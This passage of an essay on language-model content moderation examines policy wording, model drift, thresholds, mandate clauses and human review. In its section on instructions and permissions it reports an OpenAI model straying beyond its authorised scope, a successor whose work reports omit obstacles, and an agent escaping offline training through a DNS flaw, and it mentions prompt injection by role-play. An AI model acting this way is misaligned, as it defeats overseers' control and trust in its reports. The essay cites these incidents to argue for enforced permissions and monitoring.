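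The engineers also choose what counts as "the post". If they send only the words, the model receives an ordinary tribute with no sign of the group. If they include the photograph, the uniform is visible too. If they add her earlier posts, those might show that she has condemned the group for years, or that she recruits for it. Willner doubts that any system can recover all the context that matters. If one user calls another an elephant, he said, it could mean old, fat, wise or Republican, and nobody outside their relationship can tell which.

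The model also reads the post in the same stream of text as its instructions, so whoever wrote the post can try to give the model orders, which engineers call prompt injection. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested several such attacks on DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model. Role-play attacks cut its score for naming the types of violation in a text from 0.57 to 0.42 out of 1.

The model then picks a label. Palla and colleagues made their model choose one category from a fixed list, which is a sensible way to get usable answers. But if the list contains only "praise" and "no violation", a model that gives the two almost equal probability will still return one of them, and the record won't show any doubt. A third label, for posts that the policy does not settle, would make at least some of that doubt visible.

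Finally, the model writes a reason, perhaps that the post "glorifies a member of a violent organisation". This sounds like a rule, but the policy contains no such sentence, and it may not be why the model removed the post. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to repeat Wikipedia articles. It declined to repeat one on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, mainly on the grounds that the text was too long and complex, but it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. A platform can test a stated reason by changing the feature it mentions. If the platform deletes "bravest" and crops out the uniform, and the model still removes the sister's post, glorification probably wasn't the real reason.

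### Rules by the millions

Keydar and colleagues use "rules by the millions" largely to mean what fills these gaps. The written rules themselves can be very detailed. Facebook's section on hate speech grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 300 in May 2018 and 1,600 at the end of 2024, before Meta's changes of January 2025 cut it to roughly 1,300. As it grew, it gained definitions, exceptions and lists, even specifying which animals users may not compare particular groups to.

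A language model that enforces such a policy also draws on an enormous number of patterns about words, speakers and situations that it learnt in training. Keydar and colleagues treat each pattern as a tiny rule. The model's verdicts adapt to context, like those of someone applying a standard, but nobody weighs values and interests as a judge would. Instead, the model combines its patterns in a calculation too complex for anyone to follow.

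Keydar and colleagues think that training a model on many examples of literal rule-following, to hold it to the written text, would defeat the purpose of using a model. The old keyword filters followed their rules literally and removed posts in which Black Americans used a reclaimed slur among themselves. A platform that wants a model to tell this use from an attack has to let it use some judgement that the platform did not write down.

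A small experiment on Google's model Gemini illustrates the idea. The prompt gave a one-sentence definition of hate speech, which didn't mention sources, and asked for a verdict on an antisemitic claim about Jewish ownership of the American media. Gemini labelled the claim hate speech when it appeared alone, but not when it began "According to NYT". When the claim began instead with the name of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, Gemini again labelled it hate speech.

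Keydar and colleagues call this sensitivity "systematic", but three inputs are too few to establish that. The results do show that a few words of attribution can reverse a verdict. The experiment also tests something slightly different from the main claim. A one-sentence definition is itself a standard, so it's unsurprising that the model treated it as one, and Facebook's 1,300 words might have left it less room for judgment. The sister's post suggests that even a long policy will leave some, though how much is an open question.

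The model's patterns, which nobody wrote and nobody can read, aren't rules under Hart's distinction between a habit and a rule. If most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday, they have a habit, and someone who stays at home has done nothing wrong. A rule exists only where people use it as a standard, criticising those who break it and regarding that criticism as justified. People can't use the model's patterns this way, because users can't set out to follow a pattern they can't read, and reviewers can't complain that a verdict departed from it.

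For the people affected, though, the difference may not matter much. If the model removes every tribute that calls a dead fighter brave, families will learn to leave the word out, as they would if the platform had published a ban on it. Such a pattern therefore seems best described as a regularity with the effects of a rule. It settles an open question and carries over to later cases, which is enough for it to count on the four-question test, but it has no author who can defend or change it.

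The company can supply a rule by running a hundred variants of the tribute through the model, working out which details change the verdict, and writing down the result, for instance that calling a dead member brave counts as praise. The policy team then adopts or rejects that sentence, and either way somebody has made a rule. Most of the millions of decisions will never be examined this way, and most don't need to be, because they concern posts that nobody would dispute. But the method only works if the pattern in the model's verdicts stays stable long enough to describe.

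### The same policy in different words

Palla and colleagues tested how much a model's decisions depend on how a policy is phrased. They used 2,115 requests that people had typed into a music platform to generate playlists, each labeled as harmless or as one type of violation. The study reports results for six categories, including hate, self-harm and sexual content. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, received a description of each category and picked one. The researchers then varied the descriptions by changing the punctuation, using bullet points, shortening or lengthening the text, or using plain language meant for human annotators.

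Over five runs of each version, the bullet points produced the highest accuracy and the wordy version the lowest. Accuracy also changed depending on whether the same policy was formatted in the prompt as plain text, XML, YAML or JSON.

The most important result is that the version with altered punctuation and the concise version were about equally accurate. They got 78.90 and 78.97 per cent of requests right, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet they did well and badly on different categories, and gave different answers to some of the same requests. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose two prompts each judge 79 posts out of 100 correctly. If their errors fall on entirely different posts, the prompts disagree about 42 of them, which can't be seen from their accuracy scores. The decision on each of those 42 posts depends on which prompt the platform happened to choose.

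When Palla and colleagues expanded each policy from one line to a full description by adding facts and examples, accuracy rose on average, although some categories gained much more than others. Padding lowered accuracy, so the effect of a longer policy depended on what the added text contained.

There are good reasons not to make too much of these figures. Playlist requests are short, odd and quite unlike posts about politics or grief. Larger models were also less sensitive to phrasing, although in one comparison the plain-language version was still about five points more accurate on hate than the bullet points, with nearly the same overall accuracy. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. Replacing "praising" with "endorsing" should change some verdicts, so part of the variation may come from a model correctly following a different text. The results on file format are harder to explain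 this way, because converting a policy from plain text to JSON doesn't change what it forbids.

An engineer who is only allowed to "reformat" the prompt still has some power over which posts stay up. The mandate should therefore treat any edit to the prompt as a possible change to the rule, and require a rerun of old cases before the edit takes effect.

### When the rule permits what training discourages

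If a policy writer controls the model, its verdicts should change when the rule does. To test this, Dong and colleagues built a benchmark with 2,000 texts and four invented sets of rules. The rules are for comments on a live news broadcast, chat during a video-game tournament, reviews on a shopping site and discussion on a coding site. Each set permits everything it does not forbid. The shopping site forbids all insults, while the tournament chat forbids insults about gender but permits ordinary ones, because trash talk is part of the game. A model that follows the rules should therefore remove an ordinary insult from the shopping site but allow it in the chat.

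More than twenty models took the test, and they generally did worst on the tournament chat. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 on the shopping rules, meaning that 72 per cent of the texts it flagged broke them. On the tournament rules its precision was 0.51, so almost half of the texts it flagged were allowed. Dong and colleagues suggest that models respond to how offensive the words sound as well as to the rule they are given.

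This is plausible, but part of the drop is probably arithmetic. The most common label in the test set, with 591 instances, is for insults aimed at no particular group, which break the shopping rules but not the tournament rules. The tournament chat therefore very likely contains fewer violations, and precision falls when violations are rarer, even if the model applies the rules just as well. For example, a model might catch 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 20 per cent of permitted texts. If 600 of 1,000 texts break the rules, it flags 480 correctly and 80 wrongly, for a precision of 0.86. If only 300 do, it flags 240 correctly and 140 wrongly, for a precision of 0.63.

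Three language models labelled the benchmark's texts, and people stepped in only where all three disagreed, so the scores largely measure agreement with other models. If those three models shared a reluctance to permit insults, the benchmark would have counted that reluctance as correct and understated the problem.

Two possible remedies had modest effects. Dong and colleagues report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of violations the model finds. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised this score by an average of 0.03 across six models on the changing rules, and by 0.07 on the coding site's rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that the other remedy, letting the model reason step by step before answering, can harm rule-following, but their figures on the changing rules are mixed. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.1's score rose from 0.60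 to 0.65, while GLM-4.5's fell from 0.57 to 0.55.

Reasoning did hurt both models on the benchmark's other task, which was to name every violation in a text. Of the 1,400 texts, 980 broke at least one rule, and most of those broke several. A language model had produced some of the texts by merging shorter ones, so they may contain more violations than real posts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 when every violation counted equally, but 0.54 when every type of violation counted equally, because it was good at common types such as insults and much worse at rare ones such as discrimination against disabled people. A platform might remove the right post but tell its author about only one of the rules she broke, then remove the post again after she rewrote it to comply with that rule.

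The models that Dong and colleagues name date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow permissions better. Still, the result is a warning for the sister's post, because "relatives may mourn" permits something close to what developers train their models to avoid. A drafter should test what the policy allows separately from what it forbids, because a model could enforce every ban correctly and still ignore the exceptions.

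### Drift

A model's behaviour can also change while the prompt stays the same. From July to September 2025, Dai and colleagues regularly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 (added after its August release) and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and counted the refusals. This measures the limits developers put on what their chatbots will write, not how platforms moderate users' posts. It is indirectly relevant to platforms because one that rents a model also receives the developer's changes to it.

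Refusals were rare overall, ranging from 1.2 per cent of pages for GPT-5 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1, but the rates on some topics changed sharply. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent. OpenAI had not announced a change on either topic.

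These percentages rest on very few pages. GPT-5's 20 per cent came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Each round also tried each page only once, and a model can answer the same request differently each time. To test how much this mattered, Dai and colleagues reran several pages 100 times on GPT-4.1. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", a control. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page before. For a page like this, a single run is weak evidence of whether anything has changed. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, which seems fair, although they can only guess at the cause.

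The study found more stability in OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that scores text for violence, hate and similar categories. Its behaviour stayed constant between OpenAI's public updates. So a developer can keep a moderation tool stable if it chooses to, and a platform with its own copy of an open-weight model can do the same. A platform that depends on a general chatbot model has less protection. It might leave the sister's tribute up in August and take down her neighbour's almost identical one in September, even though nobody had edited the policy or the prompt.

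### One model or thousands of contractors

Willner's case for using models starts from the mistakes people make when they moderate. He argues that platforms fail mainly at sorting posts, not at choosing values. Almost everyone agreed that Facebook should allow photographs of breastfeeding, for example, but its moderators could not consistently tell them from other nudity.

In his account, a reviewer can use perhaps five or six pages of policy. Reviewers read the rules, apply them a few times, then work from a rough memory of them until a manager objects. They can't say the next day why they removed a particular post. Many also leave quickly (after about nine months on average in Airbnb's outsourced teams), so the platform is always training new reviewers. Conventional classifiers don't solve this, because they copy the same reviewers' decisions.

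A language model can take in hundreds of pages, is given the policy again with every post, and can record a reason for each decision. The policy writer can change a sentence and see the effect immediately. Previously, Willner said, writing policy was "basically astrology" about how moderators would react. He concedes that models make mistakes and have biases. But a model has one set of biases, which engineers can study and correct for, while a contract workforce's biases change whenever its members change.

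By Willner's best-known figures, twelve Facebook employees with a year's experience agreed about 40 per cent of the time when they sorted images of possible child sexual abuse into those to report and those not to. With GPT-4, he and a couple of engineers needed only a week or two to reach "90% plus consistency" with his own decisions.

The two numbers may not measure the same thing. If he meant that all twelve employees agreed on 40 per cent of the images, each of them could have been quite reliable. Twelve people who are each right 93 per cent of the time, independently of one another, will all be right on only 42 per cent of images (0.93 to the power of 12). If he meant that any two of them agreed 40 per cent of the time, they were doing badly. Both figures are his recollections from a talk, and he seems to have judged the model by how well it matched him. This is weak evidence of accuracy,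 but it is more relevant as evidence of control, because a policy writer who wants control wants a moderator who reads the text as she does.

The experiments qualify this claim without refuting it. Palla and colleagues found that rewording a policy may change verdicts the writer meant to leave alone. Dong and colleagues' evidence suggests that permitting something may be harder than forbidding it. The study by Dai and colleagues suggests that a rented model may change without any action by the writer. But none of them gave the same policy change to a group of contractors, who would almost certainly have applied it more slowly than a model and would surely have made errors of their own, as Facebook's team in India did with pictures of kissing. A fair comparison would change one sentence of a policy, give the revised policy to a model and to trained reviewers, and count the intended and unintended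 changes in their decisions after a day and after a month.

Willner's argument works well for the sister's post. Once the policy team knows about the post, it can add a sentence saying that mourning a dead member is not praise unless the post approves of the group's violence. If the model follows the new sentence, nobody has to retrain thousands of contractors.

But the team has to learn of the problem first, and human reviewers often reveal such problems by accident. When two of them reach opposite verdicts on similar tributes, a supervisor notices and asks what the policy means. A single model gives the policy writer closer control over the questions she has anticipated, but she gets less warning of others, because a model that removes every such tribute produces no disagreement.

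Predictive multiplicity, a nuisance in Palla and colleagues' experiment, could help restore that warning. They suggest comparing equally accurate prompts that phrase the policy differently to find the posts on which the verdicts diverge. A platform could do this every day with a sample of real posts. If two faithful versions of the ban on praise lead to different verdicts on the sister's tribute, the policy team has found a case that its text does not settle.

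## Setting limits on errors, sanctions and open questions

A policy team can fill gaps in its text with better drafting, but the model will still make mistakes, so somebody also has to decide how many mistakes of each kind users should put up with. Most platforms make this decision by setting a threshold.

### What a threshold decides

Suppose users publish a billion posts a day, and 0.1 per cent of them, a million posts, break a rule. Suppose also that at one threshold the system catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly removes 0.1 per cent of permitted posts, while at a higher threshold it catches 70 per cent and wrongly removes 0.01 per cent.

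| Result per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 900,000 | 700,000 |
| Violating posts left up | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Permitted posts removed | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Mistakes as a share of all removals | 53% | 12% |

At the lower threshold, more than half of the removals are mistakes even though the error rate is only 0.1 per cent, because permitted posts outnumber violating ones by 999 to one. Moving to the higher threshold spares 899,100 permitted posts but leaves up 200,000 more violations, or about 4.5 permitted posts spared for each extra violation. Engineers can work out which trade-offs are available, but they cannot determine by measurement whether this one is good.

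*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) calls the right threshold for removing a post "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant" and gives a formula for it. Let C(fn) be the harm of leaving up a violating post and C(fp) the harm of removing a permitted one. If a post has probability p of breaking the rule, the expected harm is p × C(fn) if it stays up and (1 − p) × C(fp) if it is removed. Removal therefore does less expected harm when p is above C(fp) / (C(fn) + C(fp)). Someone who thinks a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrongful removal should remove any post with more than a 17 per cent chance of breaking the rule. The threshold rises to 83 per cent for someone who thinks a wrongful removal is five times as bad as a missed violation.

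In the invented example, people should pick the lower threshold if they consider a missed violation more than 4.5 times as bad as a wrongful removal, and the higher one if they consider it less than that. Two people who put the ratio at five and four hardly disagree, but they should pick different thresholds, and the choice between thresholds decides what happens to more than a million posts a day.

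The principal should choose this ratio, in a decision that a named person signs and the platform publishes. If nobody is told to choose it, the company's commercial staff may end up doing so. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, estimated the cost of a moderation mistake from the revenue a business loses when customers leave over it. That figure is sensible for business accounting, but a user who loses a post and has nowhere else to go costs the business almost nothing, so a ratio built on lost revenue would give her very little weight.

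The ratio can reasonably differ by rule, since a missed threat, unlike a missed advertisement for fake watches, may end in a stabbing. A different ratio for each language is harder to justify, because a wrongful removal is as bad in Amharic as in English. The score at which the system acts may still have to differ by language, since accuracy varies a great deal between languages, as Wisniak notes, and the same score can produce quite different errors.

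The argument for changing the threshold in a crisis is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Suppose a war raises the share of violating posts tenfold, to 1 per cent, and the system's error rates stay the same. The higher threshold would then save 891,000 permitted posts from removal but leave up two million more violations, which is less than half a post saved for each additional violation. Someone who preferred the higher threshold in peacetime could switch to the lower one without changing her values.

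The weak point is the assumption about error rates. War also brings news footage and condemnations of atrocities, which look a lot like the violations. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its removal thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the change made Meta less likely to miss violations but led to a drastic removal of posts that broke no rule. The Board doesn't quantify either effect, so it is unclear what ratio between them Meta accepted.

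### Seven clauses

A threshold limits only one kind of decision. The table lists seven clauses that a limited mandate needs, the choice the principal must make in each, and how each tends to fail.

| Clause | What the principal has to choose | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of rules | Which written rules the AI may enforce | An entry such as "other harmful content" reopens the list |
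| Permitted sanctions | Which penalties it may impose, and for how long | Small penalties add up to a ban |
| Error ceilings | How many mistakes of each kind to tolerate, by language and group | A good average conceals a bad result for a minority |
| Actions reserved to people | What the AI may never do alone | Staff approve its proposals unread |
| Duty to refer | Which cases go back, to whom, and what happens to the post meanwhile | The model doesn't recognise the case |
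| No precedent without adoption | Who may turn a verdict into a rule, an example or training data | Copies of a verdict spread before anyone has read it |
| Emergency powers | Who declares an emergency, what changes and when it lapses | Nobody has to renew the measure, so it stays |

The closed list needs a label for "none of these". Without it, a model that rates a post as objectionable will file it under the nearest rule even if the post breaks none, and the list will limit only the reasons given for removals, not which posts are removed.

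Sanctions need more care than they usually get, because software can impose them so quickly. The Board describes a case in which a classifier removed an Instagram picture from Brazil that showed the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's rules allowed nudity for this purpose, and the picture had the words "Breast Cancer" at the top in Portuguese. If a charity had uploaded ten such pictures, the same error would have produced ten violations within minutes, possibly enough to disable the account. A mandate can prevent this by counting repeated violations of the same kind as one until a person has looked at them.

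Mild penalties may also have larger effects than their names suggest. When Meta restored a video of hostages whom Hamas had kidnapped, it added a "mark as disturbing" screen. This hid the video from users under 18 and removed it from recommendations, which the Board thought might be a disproportionate restriction on evidence of human-rights abuses. The clause should therefore list the effects of each sanction. It can also permit steps that do the user little harm if the model is wrong. For example, Meta now warns people who are about to publish a possible violation, so that they can edit the post first. Over twelve weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered such a warning.

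**Error ceilings.** A system can meet an overall ceiling on errors while making many more errors for a minority. Suppose 98 per cent of posts are in languages where the system wrongly removes 0.01 per cent of permitted posts, and the other 2 per cent are in Amharic, where it wrongly removes 1 per cent. The overall rate is just under 0.03 per cent, so the system would meet a ceiling of 0.03 per cent even though Amharic speakers lose permitted posts a hundred times as often as everyone else. Separate ceilings are harder to apply to groups such as a religious minority than to languages, because the platform would have to find out who belongs to the group. Testing the system on sample posts about the group, or in its dialect, avoids most of that problem.

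Each ceiling should be based on mistakes that people have found, not on the model's own confidence. Yadav audited a cheap commercial model, which returns probabilities instead of text, on 142,658 comments that human raters had judged toxic or not. Where the model gave a 97 per cent probability of toxicity, on average only 49 per cent of raters had called the comment toxic. A clause that allows removal "at 97 per cent confidence" may therefore ensure far less accuracy than it seems to.

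There also has to be a ceiling on missed violations, or the system could comply by removing nothing. Both ceilings make sense only for easy cases, on which informed reviewers agree. Exceeding a ceiling should trigger an automatic sanction. X cuts the daily allowance of an AI note writer whose notes fail, and a platform could similarly suspend a model's power to remove posts under one rule in one language until someone fixes the problem.

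**Reserved actions.** At a minimum, people should decide on any permanent ban, any change to a threshold and any final rejection of an appeal. The rule on appeals should be written down because platforms have automated this step. In the Board's case about a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, Meta's system removed the post based on a classifier score and then automatically rejected the user's appeal, without a person looking at the post at either stage.

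**Precedent.** Meta keeps banks of images and videos it has already ruled on, and its software applies the earlier ruling to each new copy. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of these banks, and the software removed it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 per cent won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case.

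A person had adopted that precedent, so human adoption is not enough by itself. The clause should also suspend an entry when appeals against it keep succeeding. Near-copies are another risk. In 2022 Meta gave the example of two almost identical pictures of a headline about public health. The headline was misleading in one, but a change of two words had made it true in the other. Software that treats the two as the same would apply the ruling on the misleading picture to the accurate one.

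**Emergency powers.** The clause should name who can declare an emergency, for which region and for which rules. The measure should end after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless that person renews it and publishes a reason. When it ends, the platform should recheck what it removed under the measure, so that users don't keep penalties from rules that have expired.

### Referring cases the rules do not settle

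The FCC's Administrator must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear, and an AI moderator needs the same duty. For the AI to carry it out, the platform needs a way to tell which cases the rules leave unsettled.

One trigger for referral is the model's uncertainty. The platform can refer posts whose scores fall near the threshold, or let the model return "uncertain" as an answer. Bachar and colleagues gave their models four possible answers: yes, no, inconclusive evidence and inconclusive definition. Separating the last two is useful because different people have to resolve them. If the uniform in the sister's photograph is too blurred to identify, a senior reviewer can look for more context. If the policy doesn't cover mourning, only the policy team can decide, and it should add its decision to the policy so that the same question doesn't recur with the next tribute.

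Disagreement between runs is another trigger for human review. The runs can use different versions of the post as well as of the prompt. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) applies this approach to code-mixed posts, which switch between languages. The system evaluates the original and a plain English version, and sends the post to a person if the two lead to different actions.

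The simplest trigger for human review is a list of topics that always go to human reviewers. After the Board's breast-cancer case, Meta changed Instagram's system to detect contextual signals such as text in an image. Over thirty days in early 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed.

The mandate should specify, for each rule, whether a referred post stays up while it awaits review. A threat against a named person can reasonably come down until somebody has read it, but a political joke should stay up.

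Looking for uncertainty or disagreement does not catch confident mistakes, such as the misread "Cheesehead" joke. Wisniak quotes Meta as saying it uses language models to take posts out of review queues when it is "highly confident" that they break no rule. If such a model confidently mistakes a real threat for a joke, no reviewer will see the post. Listing topics helps only if something recognises that a post is about one of them.

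Yadav's audit suggests that this is a serious problem for at least some models. It tested whether the cheap model was less confident about the quarter of comments on which human raters disagreed most. It used AUROC, which here is the chance that the model is less sure about a randomly chosen contested comment than about a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the model scored 0.46. For instance, the model gave a 96 per cent probability of toxicity to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59 per cent of raters had called toxic. Running it again wouldn't have helped identify contested comments either, because its answers barely changed over five repeats.

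The score rose to 0.75 when Yadav asked the model six separate, narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat, an insult or an obscenity, and measured how uncertain its answers were across all six. But the advantage disappeared on a second dataset, about hate speech, where the same method scored 0.52. Classifiers built to detect toxicity did better with their ordinary confidence scores, although the best of them had trained on the same collection of comments. Yadav reports that the strongest language models don't need the narrower questions, but the comparison covered only 56 comments.

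The audit has one author and relies mainly on one dataset, and disagreement among ordinary raters about toxicity is not quite the same as disagreement among informed reviewers about a rule. Still, drafters should distinguish posts that people disagree about from posts on which the system is likely to make a serious mistake, because these are often different posts. The model's confidence was the better guide to serious mistakes but was useless for finding disagreement. A clause that refers only "low-confidence cases" to human reviewers will probably miss many of the contested posts that most need them.

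Bachar and colleagues tried to predict mistakes more directly by training a second, simpler model to estimate from several signals whether a language model's verdict was right. One test used about 900 verdicts on English text by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, of which 150 were wrong. A simple measure, the gap between the probabilities of the model's two likeliest answers, flagged 331 verdicts for human review, including 117 of the mistakes. The trained predictor flagged only 148, including 105 of the mistakes. (The numbers of mistakes caught are calculated from the scores in the paper.) The predictor left people far fewer verdicts to review, but it still passed 45 wrong ones as trustworthy.

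Results on short videos in twelve languages were less encouraging. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the predictor referred 20 videos, compared with 90 for the simple measure, and the paper reports this as a 22 per cent cut in cost. However, the reported scores imply that the predictor caught only about 8 of the 45 mistakes, while the simple measure caught more than 20. The cost fell because, at the prices Bachar and colleagues had set, avoiding reviews saved more than the extra missed mistakes added. A platform that tunes its referrals this way could report an improvement while sending fewer of its real errors for review.

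The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models' confidence may be a better guide to their accuracy. Asking the study's models to reason step by step raised their confidence without making it a better guide. Reviewers therefore still need a random sample of confident verdicts, which a mandate should require of any sorter. At the higher threshold in the invented example, a random thousand removals would include about 125 mistakes, enough to show the policy team what the model is getting wrong. Sampling does little for the users affected by the other 99,800 or so mistakes, who still need a way to appeal.

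### Instructions and permissions

An instruction in the prompt not to suspend accounts works only if the model follows it. The platform can instead deny the software running the model access to the function that suspends accounts. The model might then recommend a suspension, but the recommendation would have no effect.

Limits of this second kind are easy to build for a model that only returns a label. At Meta, a separate enforcement system has long determined what happens after a model makes a prediction. Such a system can reject any label that isn't on the closed list, block any penalty the mandate doesn't permit and switch off emergency settings on their expiry date. It also gives some protection against users who hide instructions to the model in their posts, because even if the model follows them, it can't do anything the enforcement system blocks.

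The difference matters more for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and could run a moderation queue from start to finish. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Earlier that month OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within scope than GPT-5.6 Sol. Compliance with written limits can evidently improve in one version and get worse in the next, so a platform that relies on instructions has to retest them after every update.

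OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the new model's reports on its work more often omit the obstacles it met. OpenAI has also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. A platform should take its record of an AI moderator's actions from the enforcement software and treat the model's own account as a claim to check.

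Limits on an AI's permissions can also fail. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline used a flaw in the handling of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A platform with a billion posts a day would receive some 100 million posts in two and a half hours. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A moderator that can only return labels has far fewer ways to get around its restrictions than an agent with a computer, which is a good reason to give it no other permissions.

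The platform can enforce most of the seven clauses, at least in part, through permissions. It can deny the model write access to the banks, the training data and its own prompt, and a program can restrict the model to referring cases instead of deciding them when it exceeds an error ceiling. But permissions don't improve the model's judgement. If it may remove threats, no access control will stop it from removing a review of a slasher film that it mistakes for a threat. The duty to refer is the hardest clause to build in. A separate filter can pull out cases on the listed topics before the model judges them, but for everything else the platform depends on the model to detect cases the rules don't cover.

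## Providing human review and appeal

Instagram's software wrongly removed a breast-cancer picture from Brazil. Meta restored it and asked the Oversight Board to drop the case because there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, and its advice led Meta to improve the software.

Restoring the picture corrected one decision. The change to the software also corrected similar decisions for other users, including those who had never heard of the case. Human review has to do both to keep an AI subordinate. If reviewers only restore individual posts, the AI's interpretation of the rule still applies to everyone who doesn't appeal.

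Most people whose posts are removed don't appeal. At the lower threshold in the invented example, the platform removes 1,899,000 posts a day, 999,000 of them wrongly. Suppose users appeal 5 per cent of the wrongful removals and 5 per cent of the correct ones. Reviewers then see 49,950 of the wrongful removals, and even if they decide every appeal correctly, 949,050 permitted posts stay down.

To correct a pattern of mistaken removals, a reviewer has to record why she restored a post, so that the policy team can fill a gap in the rule or the engineers can fix a fault in the model. Somebody then has to find the other posts the model removed for the same reason and restore them without waiting for appeals.

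Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to its bank of images for automatic removal. It reversed about 210 of the resulting removals on appeal but left the cartoon in the bank, which shows how easily a company can correct individual decisions without fixing their cause. At two minutes each, those appeals would have taken about seven hours to review. One person with the authority to remove the cartoon from the bank could have resolved them all in half an hour, along with the cases of users who never appealed.

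### Why a person in the loop may do neither

Many laws are based on the assumption that a person who can overrule an algorithm will catch its mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some call for officials to use their own discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

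Green's first objection is that people are bad at reviewing algorithms' decisions. They tend to accept an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it, a habit called automation bias. London police checking matches from a live facial-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. People who do overrule an algorithm often make things worse. American judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. A mandate that required reviewers to reverse, say, one verdict in ten would therefore achieve little, because they might reverse the wrong ones.

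Green also objects that promising human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and that when the system fails, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little control over it. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval. A platform's mandate can require the evidence, but there is no obvious body to give the approval, for the same reasons that no electorate can authorise the platform's rules.

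Newer experiments mostly support his first objection, though they also show that how a platform presents a case to reviewers matters a good deal. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82 per cent of slips such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the rules for what counts as an emission.

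The experiment used ten tables, so each percentage rests on very few of them, and reading tables is unlike judging speech. But the gap is worrying for moderation, because a model that misreads a rule makes the kind of error that people missed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference. When people had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A platform that requires a written reason for restoring a post, but none for keeping it down, might similarly discourage its reviewers from restoring posts, so it should require the same effort for both decisions.

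Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, ran an experiment closer to moderation. They asked 450 people in Germany to report the illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the legal provision each one broke. An AI suggested a single provision to one group, with a short reason, and gave another group arguments for and against several provisions. The last group had no help. Everyone with an AI assistant received good advice on one of the two illegal posts and bad advice on the other.

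When the advice was bad, 46 per cent of participants given a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74 per cent of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was good, the figures were 87 and 82 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The most damaging advice named a provision close to the right one. Participants who saw both sides took longer, with a median of 236 seconds for a post with good advice, against 204 for those given a single suggestion. They weren't more lenient. Where the bad advice named too broad an offence, over 80 per cent of each group chose a severe penalty. The participants were ordinary users reporting posts, and trained moderators may defer less to the advice, or possibly more if they have a queue to clear.

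People who often agree with a wrong AI may be facing hard questions rather than deferring to it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The model had low confidence on these questions, and they seem to have been hard for everyone. Scepticism gained people little when they didn't know the answer, since those who rejected a wrong suggestion still got only 29 per cent of the questions right.

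Some evidence points the other way. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing default judgments, which courts give against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and its good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt them. However, the assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement they checked, so agreeing with it was usually right. By contrast, more than half of the appealed removals on the invented platform are mistakes, so a reviewer who habitually trusts the model would be wrong more often than right.

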